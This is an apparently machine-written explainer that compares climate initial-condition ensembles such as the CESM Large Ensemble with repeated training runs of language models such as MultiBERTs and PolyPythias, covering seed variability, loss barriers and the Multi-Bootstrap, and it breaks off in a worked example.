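# Ensembles of AI training runs compared with climate initial-condition ensembles

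## What is an initial-condition ensemble, and what is its counterpart in machine learning?

An initial-condition ensemble is a set of runs of one climate model under identical outside influences, each starting from a slightly different state. Climate scientists use these ensembles because the climate also fluctuates on its own, and a single run mixes those fluctuations with the changes caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. The average of many runs shows the changes those influences cause, and the spread around the average shows how much the runs vary by chance.

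Machine learning has a similar practice. Training a neural network involves random choices, so training a model twice with only those choices changed produces two different models. A few research groups have repeated the same training many times and released all the resulting models. The best-known sets for language models are MultiBERTs, with 25 models, and PolyPythias, with 50 training runs across five model sizes. Developers of the largest models apparently train each of them only once, so it is unclear how much of the climate scientists' reasoning applies to those models.

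### Chaos and forcing

The atmosphere is chaotic. Identical starting states lead to identical futures, but slightly different ones soon lead to weather that is completely different in its details. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this behaviour in 1963. According to *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), a paper on AI weather models, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially, so a forecast for more than a few days ahead needs an estimate of its uncertainty. Weather services get that estimate by running the forecast many times. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses 50 perturbed runs.

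Scientists can project the climate of 2100, even though nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead, because a climate projection concerns averages and frequencies, and models can compute how outside drivers change these. These drivers, which climate scientists call forcing, include greenhouse gases, industrial haze, volcanic eruptions and changes in sunlight. The part of an outcome that forcing causes is the forced response. The rest is internal variability, which comes from processes inside the climate system and would continue even if the forcing never changed. Examples include a run of cold winters or an El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years.

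### The CESM Large Ensemble

*The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the most widely used initial-condition ensembles. The ensemble's climate model couples the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice on a grid of about one degree.

They began with a control run of many centuries, holding the forcing at its 1850 level. Because the forcing is constant in such a run, any variation after the model has settled is internal variability. They picked a date from this run at random, 1 January of year 402, and used the model's state on that date to start the first member, or individual run, of the ensemble. Member 1 ran from 1850 to 2100 under changing forcing. The team then copied its complete state on 1 January 1920 to create the other members. In members 3 to 30, they changed only the air temperatures, by random amounts of about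 10⁻¹⁴ K, which is the size of the computer's rounding error. For technical reasons, they instead gave member 2 ocean temperatures lagged by one day. All 30 members ran to 2100 with the same historical forcing up to 2005 and the same high-emissions scenario after that.

The influence of the starting state on the atmosphere faded within weeks, and the members diverged. By 2100 every member had warmed by about 5 K, and they differed by only about 0.4 K, so any single member would have given nearly the same result for global temperature as the full ensemble.

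Regional trends differ widely between members. Between 1979 and 2012, winters on the US East Coast warmed by about 3 K in member 6 and cooled by about 3 K in member 13. Much of Eurasia cooled by nearly 2 K in member 7 and warmed by about 3 K in member 17. In the projections for 2013 to 2046, Asian winters cool by 3 K in one member and warm by 6 K in another. All members use the same equations and emissions, and they differ only because of a change in the fourteenth decimal place of the initial conditions.

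Wills, Sippel and Barnes (2020), in *Separating forced and unforced components of climate change*, explain why the global average temperature varies much less than regional temperatures. Internal variability mainly moves heat from one region to another, or between the ocean and the air, so one region's gain is largely another's loss and the global average changes little. How much a single run reveals therefore depends heavily on whether one is studying the global average or a particular region.

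Kay and colleagues call this difficulty the "single realization problem", where a realization is one outcome of a process that could have turned out otherwise. The average pattern hardly ever appears in any single member. The problem also affects statistical tests. The projected increase in heat waves between the 2010s and the 2040s is statistically significant almost everywhere on the map with all 30 members, but in far fewer places with member 6 alone, although the model and the forcing are the same. The real climate is also a single realization, which complicates checking a model against observations.

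### What averaging does

The reasoning fits in one line. Let $x_i$ be the outcome in member $i$, for instance the warming of some region over 34 years. Then

$$x_i = F + e_i$$

where $F$ is the forced response, the same in every member, and $e_i$ is the internal deviation, which differs from member to member and is zero on average. The mean of $N$ members is

$$\bar{x} = F + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N}{N}$$

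Positive and negative deviations partly cancel. If the $N$ deviations are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, their sum has variance $N\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ to get the mean divides the variance by $N^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/N$. The typical error of the mean is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$.

In an invented region, forcing causes 1.0 K of warming and internal deviations have a standard deviation of 1.5 K. Four members draw deviations of +1.8, −0.9, −1.6 and +1.1 K, so their temperature changes are 2.8, 0.1, −0.6 and 2.1 K. Someone who saw only the third member would conclude that the region is cooling, and someone who saw only the first would estimate the warming at nearly three times its forced value. The mean of the four is 1.1 K, which is closer to the forced value than usual, since the typical error with four members is 1.5/√4, or 0.75 K. That error falls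 to 0.5 K with nine members, 0.27 K with thirty and 0.15 K with a hundred. If the deviations follow a bell curve, about one single run in four shows cooling, compared with roughly one nine-member mean in forty.

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. According to *Strength in Numbers*, by Deser, Lehner and colleagues, climate scientists often need 10 to 100 members, depending on the quantity, place and period they are studying.

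A precise average is still a poor guide to any one outcome. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a neural network that imitates the atmosphere, gives the formula. If the real outcome behaves statistically like one more member, the expected squared error of an $M$-member mean as a prediction of it is $(1 + 1/M)\,\sigma^2$. Adding members shrinks the $1/M$ term, but the 1 remains because the real outcome has its own deviation from the forced response. In the invented region, a hundred members determine the forced response to within about 0.15 K, but the warming that actually occurs will still typically differ from the prediction by 1.5 K.

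Forcing can change $\sigma$ as well as $F$, a complication the equation doesn't show. Kay and colleagues found much the same spread in 34-year winter temperature trends for the preindustrial climate, the recent past and the near future. But Rodgers, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Ubiquity of human-induced changes in climate variability*, ran 100 members of the successor model, CESM2, and found that human-caused forcing significantly changes the variance of a broad range of quantities. Detecting such a change requires looking at the spread across members at each date, because averaging over members removes it.

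### Differences between models, and the choice of starting states

Two climate projections can disagree by chance, but also because research centres build their models differently and the models respond differently to the same forcing. This second source of disagreement is called structural uncertainty. The two sources are easy to confuse in CMIP, the international project that collects runs from many centres, because most centres contribute only a few runs each. Deser and colleagues report that internal variability accounts for about half of the spread between CMIP models in the temperature, precipitation and runoff changes projected for North America and Europe over the next 50 years. Treating the whole spread as scientific disagreement would therefore overestimate how much further research can reduce it, because better models can reduce structural uncertainty but can do little about internal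 variability once the influence of the starting state has gone.

With several large ensembles, researchers can measure both. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) used seven, each from a different model, in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*. They averaged each ensemble to get that model's forced response. The variance among the seven averages gave the structural part of the uncertainty, and the variance among the members of each ensemble gave the internal part. A third part covers the choice of emissions scenario. Before such ensembles existed, researchers had to fit a smooth curve to one run per model and treat the curve as the forced response and the remainder as internal variability. Lehner and colleagues found that this shortcut works well for the globe, with a potential bias below 20%, but that the bias can reach 50% for quantities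 like temperature in the British Isles. Large ensembles have since become more common, and *Disentangling Internal and Forced Climate Variability with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) puts the number now available at eighteen or more.

The size of the initial change also matters. Atmospheric disturbances grow fast, so a change of 10⁻¹⁴ K is enough to make the weather differ between members. The ocean changes far more slowly, and the 30 CESM members started from essentially the same ocean state, so their spread omits any variability due to different initial ocean states. Deser and colleagues call the tiny atmospheric changes "micro perturbations" and completely different starting states, including the ocean, "macro perturbations".

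The 100-member CESM2 ensemble varies the starting state of both the ocean and the atmosphere, according to the Climate Data Gateway's *CESM2 Large Ensemble* page. Twenty members start from twenty different years of a long control run. The other eighty form four groups of twenty. Each group has its own initial ocean state, which the designers chose by the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation (the system of currents that carries warm water north). Members within a group differ only by initial air-temperature changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ K. Comparing the groups shows how much of the spread comes from the ocean and how much from the atmosphere. Members 51 to 100 ran with a smoothed version of the emissions from burning vegetation, which alters the forcing between 1990 and 2020, so an average over all hundred members mixes two slightly different experiments.

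### How a training run works

A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. A typical language model takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The computer then takes a batch of text, makes predictions, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions fell short of the actual text. It works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly, and moves on to the next batch. In the *PolyPythias* runs (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), this cycle repeats 143,000 times, with 1,024 sequences of text in each batch.

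The training recipe is everything the developer fixes beforehand: the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the optimiser (the rule for turning the computed directions into weight changes), the settings, and the length of training. A training run is one execution of the recipe, from starting weights to finished model. The random seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run.

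Developers train modern language models in more than one phase. Pretraining, the phase just described, uses an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on smaller, more selective material. For present-day assistants, developers usually call this later training post-training, and AI Futures' *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* divides it into two parts. In one, developers reinforce answers that fit the values they want, such as honesty. In the other, the model attempts coding, mathematics and similar problems, and training reinforces the strategies that reach correct answers. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), pretraining typically accounts for most of the computing and data. Every phase involves random choices, so a researcher can repeat the fine-tuning alone from one pretrained checkpoint or repeat everything from the start.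 Only repeating everything shows how much the random choices across all phases affect the result, and it takes far more computing.

Mathematically, training resembles a climate run. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write it as one rule that the computer applies over and over:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(\theta_t;\, \xi_{t+1})$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after step $t$, and $\xi_{t+1}$ for the random influences on the next step, such as which texts are in the batch. A climate model likewise computes each new state from the previous state and the forcing at that moment.

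### The correspondence

With this vocabulary the two practices line up as follows.

| Climate ensemble | Repeated training |
|---|---|
| One climate model under one forcing | One training recipe |
| Starting state | Random seed |
| Member | One trained model |
| Regional temperature trend, or another measured outcome | Test score, or another measured outcome |
| Forced response, estimated by the average over members | What the recipe produces on average over seeds |
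| Internal variability | Run-to-run variation |
| Structural uncertainty between climate models | Differences between recipes |

The equation $x_i = F + e_i$ also applies to training runs, where $F$ is the average score the recipe yields and $e_i$ is the deviation caused by one run's seed. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) defines the same quantity as $F$, the expected performance over all possible seeds, and estimates it by the mean over the seeds that were run. The paper distinguishes the artifact, which is one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Most published findings about a language model concern an artifact, but readers often take them as findings about the procedure, which is the single realization problem.

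The averaging applies to measured outcomes, not the models themselves. A climate scientist can average thirty temperature maps and get a sensible map. But averaging the weights of two networks works only if both ended up in the same low-loss region, as Kwok and colleagues explain. Otherwise, the averaged network performs worse than either original.

The analogy is looser when it comes to how long the perturbation lasts. A CESM member is perturbed only once, in 1920, whereas a seed also sets the order of the data and so affects training until the last step. Kwok and colleagues removed this difference by training two copies of a network on the same data in the same order and perturbing only the weights of one. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge, which is about as close to the 10⁻¹⁴ K experiment as machine learning gets. But the distance between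 the copies did not grow at the exponential rate that chaos theory predicts, so training is sensitive to its starting point without being chaotic in the full textbook sense.

An ordinary change of seed replaces all the random starting weights at once, so it is more like the macro perturbations of CESM2 than a rounding error.

Unlike a forced response, the average score of a recipe also has no baseline. Climate scientists measure warming relative to an earlier period, and a control run shows what happens without the forcing. To learn what one ingredient causes, such as a particular body of text in the training data, a researcher needs repeated runs of a second recipe without that ingredient.

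Machine-learning researchers already use the word "ensemble" in another sense. They train several networks with different seeds and combine their answers by vote, because the combined answer tends to be right more often than the individual ones. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) lists this among the safe uses of seeds and quotes projects that combined five or eight such models. These networks are used together as one system, and the vote removes their disagreements, whereas in a climate-style ensemble the disagreements are half of what the researcher wants to measure. The same 25 models could be used for either purpose.

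### Has anyone drawn the comparison before?

The researchers who built the language-model suites took their methods from statistics. Sellam and colleagues base their analysis on the bootstrap, a standard technique that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. van der Wal and colleagues use the phrase "initial conditions" for what the seed determines, but they measure stability by the standard deviation across seeds, an ordinary statistical measure. Kwok and colleagues borrow openly from the theory of dynamical systems, including the butterfly effect. None of them copied the climate ensembles, and the methods are probably alike because both fields needed the same arithmetic.

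Researchers who train neural networks to predict weather and climate combine the two practices, and in their work the seed can belong in a different row of the table. The forecasting system in *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) varies the starting weather to represent uncertainty about the current state of the atmosphere. It also uses several networks trained from different random weights, and the differences between them represent "model uncertainty". The seed's role here is therefore nearer to structural uncertainty than to the starting state.

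Both assignments are correct because they concern different processes. A forecaster is studying the weather, and two trained networks are alternative models of it. A researcher studying how AI models develop treats training as the process and the seed as its initial condition. MultiBERTs and PolyPythias are comparable to the CESM ensemble in this second sense.

McGibbon and colleagues varied both the training seed and the starting state in one experiment. They trained their climate network with four seeds, then ran each trained network from several starting states of the atmosphere. The seed made little difference among the networks they chose to keep. Errors in the long-term average climate varied by less than 20% between seeds for every quantity, the warming curves from 1940 onwards looked the same by eye, and all four networks stayed stable in runs of 1,000 years. But with longer pretraining,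 two of the four seeds produced networks with temperature errors above 1.5 K in 81-year runs from their worst starting state. Scores on the five-year test that the developers used throughout training had levelled off for all four and did not reveal these errors.

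## Why do two runs of the same recipe produce different models?

Two runs of the same recipe usually have different random seeds, which give them different starting weights and a different data order. The starting weights have to be random because neurons that started out identical would all learn the same thing. Image models usually train on randomly flipped or cropped copies of each picture, which researchers call data augmentation, and the seed also determines these changes.

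Hardware arithmetic is another source of randomness, and the seed does not control it. Computers round every result to a limited number of digits, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel and do not always use the same order. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a 0.003% difference in the output of one such operation. Programmers can force the chip to use a fixed order, but this slows the operations by about 15%.

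### Why one source is enough

Summers and Dinneen tested whether each source of randomness adds its own share of the spread, so that removing one makes the runs more alike. They used a small network that sorts photographs into ten categories. For each condition, they trained 100 networks, letting one source vary and holding the others fixed.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Pictures on which two runs disagree |
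|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Everything | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Rounding differences alone produced nearly the full spread between runs. Similarly, two runs of a small language model disagreed on 17.3% of predictions when only the starting weights differed, and on 17.4% when everything differed.

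They then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They changed the last binary digit of one starting weight, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. The two ended up as different networks, though both were about 90% accurate. Over many repetitions, the one-bit change produced roughly as much spread as any other source.

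This explains the results in the table. Every source of variation disturbs the weights a little, and training amplifies the disturbance until the runs are about as far apart as the recipe allows. Adding a second source makes almost no difference, because the first has already separated the runs. This amplification requires a network with more than one layer. With a single layer, the loss has only one minimum, and runs that differ by one bit stay close together throughout training.

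Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment with thousands of runs and found that the amplification takes time. After 64 passes through the data, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 with everything varied. After 4 passes the figures were 0.38 and 0.45, so the other sources still added to the spread. Jordan argues that most of this spread is harmless in practice. The paper also lists earlier studies that contradict each other, including one that found fixing the data order made no difference and another that found data order mattered more than starting weights. This disagreement may partly come from differences in training length and learning rate (the size of each weight change), since a source's separate contribution depends on how far the amplification has gone.

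### A test with language models

An appendix to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with language models of 300 million weights. Each model trained on 200 million tokens (words or word fragments), and the only random choices were the starting weights and the data order. With five models in each condition, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

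If the two sources acted independently and their effects simply added up, their variances would add too, and the standard deviation with both varied would be

$$\sqrt{0.0076^2 + 0.0072^2} \approx 0.0105$$

The measured value is lower. We can split a run's deviation from the average into three parts: $a$, which depends only on the starting weights, $b$, which depends only on the data order, and $c$, which depends on the particular combination. Call their variances $A$, $B$ and $C$. Varying both sources gives a variance of $A + B + C$. Varying only the weights gives $A + C$ on average, and varying only the order gives $B + C$. Adding the two single-source variances and subtracting the total leaves $C$. With the figures from Kim and colleagues, $C$ is about 63% of the total. Taken at face value, this means that most of the variance comes from the particular combination, so starting weights that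 do well with one data order need not do well with another.

Five runs are far too few to establish this. If the losses follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.0082 estimated from five runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.005 to 0.024, which easily includes 0.0105. Separating the two values by two standard errors would take around fifty runs per condition. The case that one source is enough therefore rests on the image experiments, which had 100 or more runs per condition, and the language-model figures are only consistent with it. Kim and colleagues found further support by combining the predictions of several models, which helps only if the models differ. Varying either source alone gave most of the benefit, and data order helped slightly more.

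A seed can matter much more when a recipe is close to failing. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four language-model runs that differed only in seed, all trained on text with noise deliberately mixed in. In two of them the loss shot up and did not recover, while the other two stayed stable. With clean text, none of 20 seeds failed at any model size the researchers tried.

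### Perturbing a run partway through

The experiments so far change something at the start and look at the end. Kwok and colleagues, whose single-weight perturbation the previous section mentioned, wanted to know when during training a small change matters. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the starting weights $\theta_0$.
2. Train the network until step $t$.
3. Copy it, and add a small random change to the weights of one copy.
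4. Train both copies to the end, step $T$, with the same data in the same order and every other random choice identical.
5. Measure how different the two finished networks, $\theta_T$ and $\theta'_T$, are.

Without the change in step 3, the two copies come out exactly identical, so any difference at the end comes from that change.

Accuracy is a poor measure for the last step, because two very different networks can have the same accuracy. The main measure is the loss barrier, which shows whether both networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the training loss of a network with weights $\theta$. The barrier is

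$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta_T + (1-\alpha)\theta'_T\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta_T) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta'_T)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss of a blend of the two networks, in which each weight is $\alpha$ times its value in one network plus $1 - \alpha$ times its value in the other. The other two terms subtract the average of the two networks' losses, weighted in the same proportion. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and their worst blend has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.4. If no blend has a higher loss than the weighted average, the barrier is zero and the networks share a basin.

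Barriers between independently pretrained language models can be very high. Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of such models, and the averaged model scored close to random guessing on standard tests, although each original model worked well on its own.

In their main experiment, Kwok and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 25,000 steps. Changing a single weight at the very start was enough to create a barrier, even though the change was well below the noise that hardware arithmetic produces. The same perturbations applied at about step 125, 0.5% of the way through, left a much smaller barrier. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, had any effect. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, and so were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start, but combining the two did not remove the early sensitivity.

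Kwok and colleagues found that the barrier between two copies did not fall when they reordered the neurons of one to match the other as closely as they could. This matters because neurons within a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so two networks might look far apart only because their neurons are in a different order. A better matching method might still lower the barrier, but they think this unlikely.

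Like the distance between the weights, the barrier did not grow exponentially. The size of the perturbation also mattered less than in textbook chaos, where a small initial difference $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$, so a perturbation ten times larger gives a distance ten times larger. In the image experiments, the curves for large and small perturbations were nearly indistinguishable, which fits the earlier finding that changing one bit has as much effect as changing the seed.

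### When training settles down

The atmosphere stays chaotic throughout a climate run, so the tiny temperature change that separated the CESM members in 1920 would also separate them if it were made in 2050. In the image experiments of Kwok and colleagues, however, training was most sensitive to small changes during its first steps and then became more stable.

Some of this settling is expected from the recipe. A late perturbation has less time to grow, and the training steps are smaller because the learning rate falls towards the end of the run. But the falling learning rate cannot explain the sharp drop in sensitivity by step 125, because the rate was still rising then.

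Summers and Dinneen found a much slower decline. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let a source of randomness vary. The final accuracies were nearly as spread out as if it had varied from the start. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and then kept everything identical. The studies also used different measures, and networks in the same basin, with no barrier between them, can still classify individual pictures differently.

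Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, found a less regular pattern in a language model with 77 million weights. They took ten checkpoints from a run of 5,000 steps, made a single change of size 10⁻⁵ at each, and trained the altered and unaltered copies on the same data. After 200 steps, the copies from step 2,000 favoured different next tokens in 35.7% of cases, while the copies from step 4,000 stayed close. In two runs with other seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, so the sensitive period can fall in the middle of a run and its timing depends on the seed. In all three runs, sensitivity was again lowest late in training, at step 4,000 or 5,000.

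These differences barely showed in the loss. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the perturbation at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers, but the score stayed at 56.0%. Each question has two choices, so 56% is not far above guessing, and many of the changed answers were probably close calls. Liu and colleagues explain the steady loss the same way: when a model's top choices have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change can alter which one ranks first without changing the probabilities much.

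They also found that disturbing only the optimiser's running averages separated the copies about as much as disturbing the weights did. Adam, the family of optimisers that most language-model recipes use, keeps these averages of past weight adjustments and uses them to set the next adjustment. To repeat a run exactly from a checkpoint, a researcher therefore needs the averages as well as the weights, much as a climate modeller needs the state of both the ocean and the air.

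The effect was much smaller in OLMo-1B, an open language model with about 1.5 billion weights. After 1,000 steps, the copies favoured a different next token in only 2.3% of cases. Liu and colleagues trained the small model from scratch but started OLMo-1B from a version that had already finished its pretraining, so the difference does not show that larger models are more stable.

Because of this difference in timing, a single long run is less informative about the ensemble in AI training than in climate modeling. An atmosphere that stays chaotic keeps moving through its range of possible weather, so researchers can learn much of what an ensemble would show from one very long control run. But a training run that has settled in one basin stays there, so they can learn little from its later checkpoints about where other seeds would have led.

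### Fine-tuning can become less stable again

Kwok and colleagues found that small image classifiers with more pretraining were more stable during fine-tuning, as we would expect if training simply became steadier with time. After long pretraining on one set of pictures, perturbing the starting weights by up to 1% of their size left almost no barrier when the network trained on another set.

Language models did not follow the same rule. The researchers fine-tuned one of the MultiBERTs models on several language tasks, starting from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. On two tasks that involve judging whether one text supports or answers another, the model with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned a version of OLMo on school mathematics problems. They suggest that a heavily pretrained model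 may fit its original data so closely that it becomes brittle when the data change, but they did not test this explanation. So even when pretraining is stable by the end, fine-tuning twice from the same checkpoint may not produce similar models.

### What remains of the starting weights

A run could be very sensitive to small changes early in training and still end up with no memory of its starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied this memory in image classifiers by varying the overall scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. They measured how much test accuracy, averaged over ten seeds, depended on that scale.

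The effect of scale depended on the optimiser and its settings. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network had learned at least 99.5% of its training pictures. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 made almost no difference. With Adam, the gap between the best and worst scales shrank to 4.3 percentage points. The gap disappeared with a standard, well-tuned recipe that used a higher learning rate and weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

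A network with only two weights, $p$ and $q$, shows why such memory can last. Suppose it predicts $pqx$ for an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, so that its loss is $(pqx-y)^2$. Write $r = 2x(pqx-y)$. If training takes infinitely small steps, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -rq, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -rp, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(p^2-q^2) = -2rpq + 2rpq = 0$$

The network can learn the right answer perfectly while $p^2 - q^2$ keeps its random starting value. Weight decay shrinks this quantity directly. The finite, noisy steps of ordinary training also shrink it, but much more slowly. Adam shrinks it faster because it rescales the steps for each weight separately.

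Das and colleagues propose a clock for each of these mechanisms, which adds up its strength over the run:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{decay}} = \lambda\sum_k \eta_k, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{Adam}} = \sum_k \eta_k$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $B$ is the number of examples in a batch, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. For the low-learning-rate runs, the noise clock reached only about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, which is why the extra training did not help. In another group of runs, the accuracy gap was still 17.4 points when the weight-decay clock was at 0.94, but less than 1 point when the clock reached 4.7. Das and colleagues proved the underlying behaviour only for simple linear networks and treat the clocks as a guide for real networks.

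These experiments concern the scale of the starting weights, which is part of the recipe because the developer chooses it. Two seeds can still produce different models even when training removes the effect of that scale. The image recipes of Summers and Dinneen, and of Jordan, combined a high learning rate with the same weight decay as the recipe that removed all effect of the starting scale, yet their runs disagreed on 5% to 11% of pictures.

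In language models, some trace of the seed appears to survive training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and found that they produced certain tokens far more often than chance would predict. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, the most common output was token number 23,062 with one seed and token number 20,694 with another. The second model produced its most common token for up to 10% of inputs, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. The bias was far weaker in a small network of a different design. Li and colleagues report that these biases persist through training, and they used them to tell apart finished models that differed only in their starting weights.

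Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could also tell which of several models had written a text when the models had trained on exactly the same data, in some cases when only the seed differed. This could happen even if the models retained nothing of their starting weights, since two runs that diverge early could each develop distinct writing patterns later. The token preferences are stronger evidence that the starting weights leave a lasting trace, because those preferences exist before training begins. But a trace that identifies a model can be very faint, and it does not imply that the seed has affected what the model can do.

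## What did 25 retrainings of BERT show?

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It has about 110 million weights and learned by predicting words that its developers had hidden in ordinary text. Researchers fine-tune it for specific tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, rather than using it to write answers like a chatbot. Thousands of papers have reported its performance, and most used the same few released checkpoints.

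Sellam and colleagues wanted to know which of those findings came from BERT's training recipe and which came from the particular checkpoint that everyone had downloaded. Testing that checkpoint is enough to show that it links nurses with women, but a researcher has to run the recipe several times to claim that the recipe produces models that do so.

### The 25 runs

Sellam and colleagues released 25 new BERT models in 2021 and presented them at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022. They trained each model for two million steps on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, with 256 sequences of text per step. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, so the whole set took about 43,000 chip-hours. The runs differed in both their starting weights and their data order, so researchers cannot use the set to separate the effects of the two.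 For five of the runs, the team also released 28 checkpoints from each, saved during training.

How much the models differ depends on the test. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, calculated the spread from the suite's published predictions. Across the 25 seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 percentage points on MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.5 points on a test of film reviews. On RTE, a much smaller test of the same kind as MNLI, it was 6.1 points, around an average accuracy of 63%. They attribute the large spread on RTE to unstable fine-tuning.

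Models with similar accuracy on MNLI could still behave differently on unusual sentences. Sellam and colleagues also tested the MNLI models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. "The judge thanked the guard" does not imply "The guard thanked the judge", but a model that relies on shared words will answer that it does. Researchers already knew that scores on such pairs vary widely when the same BERT checkpoint is fine-tuned a hundred times. The new suite showed that the pretraining seed adds to this variation. On the pairs where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint agreed on these pairs 88.3% of the time, and two from different checkpoints agreed 81.9% of the time. On MNLI itself, the corresponding agreement rates were 93.6%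 and 90.1%.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

An average score over 25 models is uncertain because it depends on which random seeds and which test questions were used. The uncertainty from test questions has no close counterpart in a climate ensemble, where a modeller can read the temperature of every grid cell directly. Sellam and colleagues developed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap to estimate both kinds of uncertainty together.

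Let $z_{ij}$ be the score of model $j$ on test example $i$, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $n_s$ seeds, and so $n_s$ models, and $n_x$ examples, the average score is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_s\,n_x}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} z_{ij}$$

The average $\hat\theta$ is an estimate of $\theta$, the expected score over all possible seeds and test examples. To find out how far off it might be, the method proceeds as follows:

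1. Draw $n_s$ seeds at random from the $n_s$ available ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw $n_x$ test examples in the same way, independently of the seeds.
3. Compute the average score of the drawn models on the drawn examples, and call it $\hat\theta^*$.
4. Repeat many times (1,000 times in the gender-bias study below).

The spread of $\hat\theta^*$ around $\hat\theta$ approximates the unknown spread of $\hat\theta$ around $\theta$. If researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model several times, they average over those repetitions in step 3.

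The two separate draws matter because the 1,500 scores, from 25 models on 60 questions each, are not independent. A hard question lowers most models' scores, and a poor model does worse on many questions. Drawing all the scores for a model or question together preserves these correlations.

Sellam and colleagues proved that the bootstrap approximation becomes exact as the numbers of seeds and examples grow together. But in simulations, Knopov and Shvai found that this kind of bootstrap gives confidence intervals that are too narrow with only a few runs when most of the variation comes from the seed. They recommend a simpler test for three runs or fewer.

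Researchers often want to compare two procedures, such as ordinary training and a modified version. They estimate the difference by subtracting the baseline's average score from the modified version's, $\hat\delta = \hat\theta_{\text{mod}} - \hat\theta_{\text{base}}$. If the modification is supposed to raise the score, the p-value is the share of draws in which this difference is negative.

In a paired design, researchers build each modified model from one of the baseline models, for example by training it further. The method then draws the same seeds for both versions, so each modified model stays paired with its own baseline. In an unpaired design, researchers train the modified models from scratch, so a modified model has no matching baseline. The method then draws seeds separately for each version but still uses the same test examples for both.

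### A worked example

Suppose that three models each answer four questions before and after some extra training. The numbers are invented, and 1 marks a right answer.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A, before | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Seed A, after | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Seed B, before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Seed B, after | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
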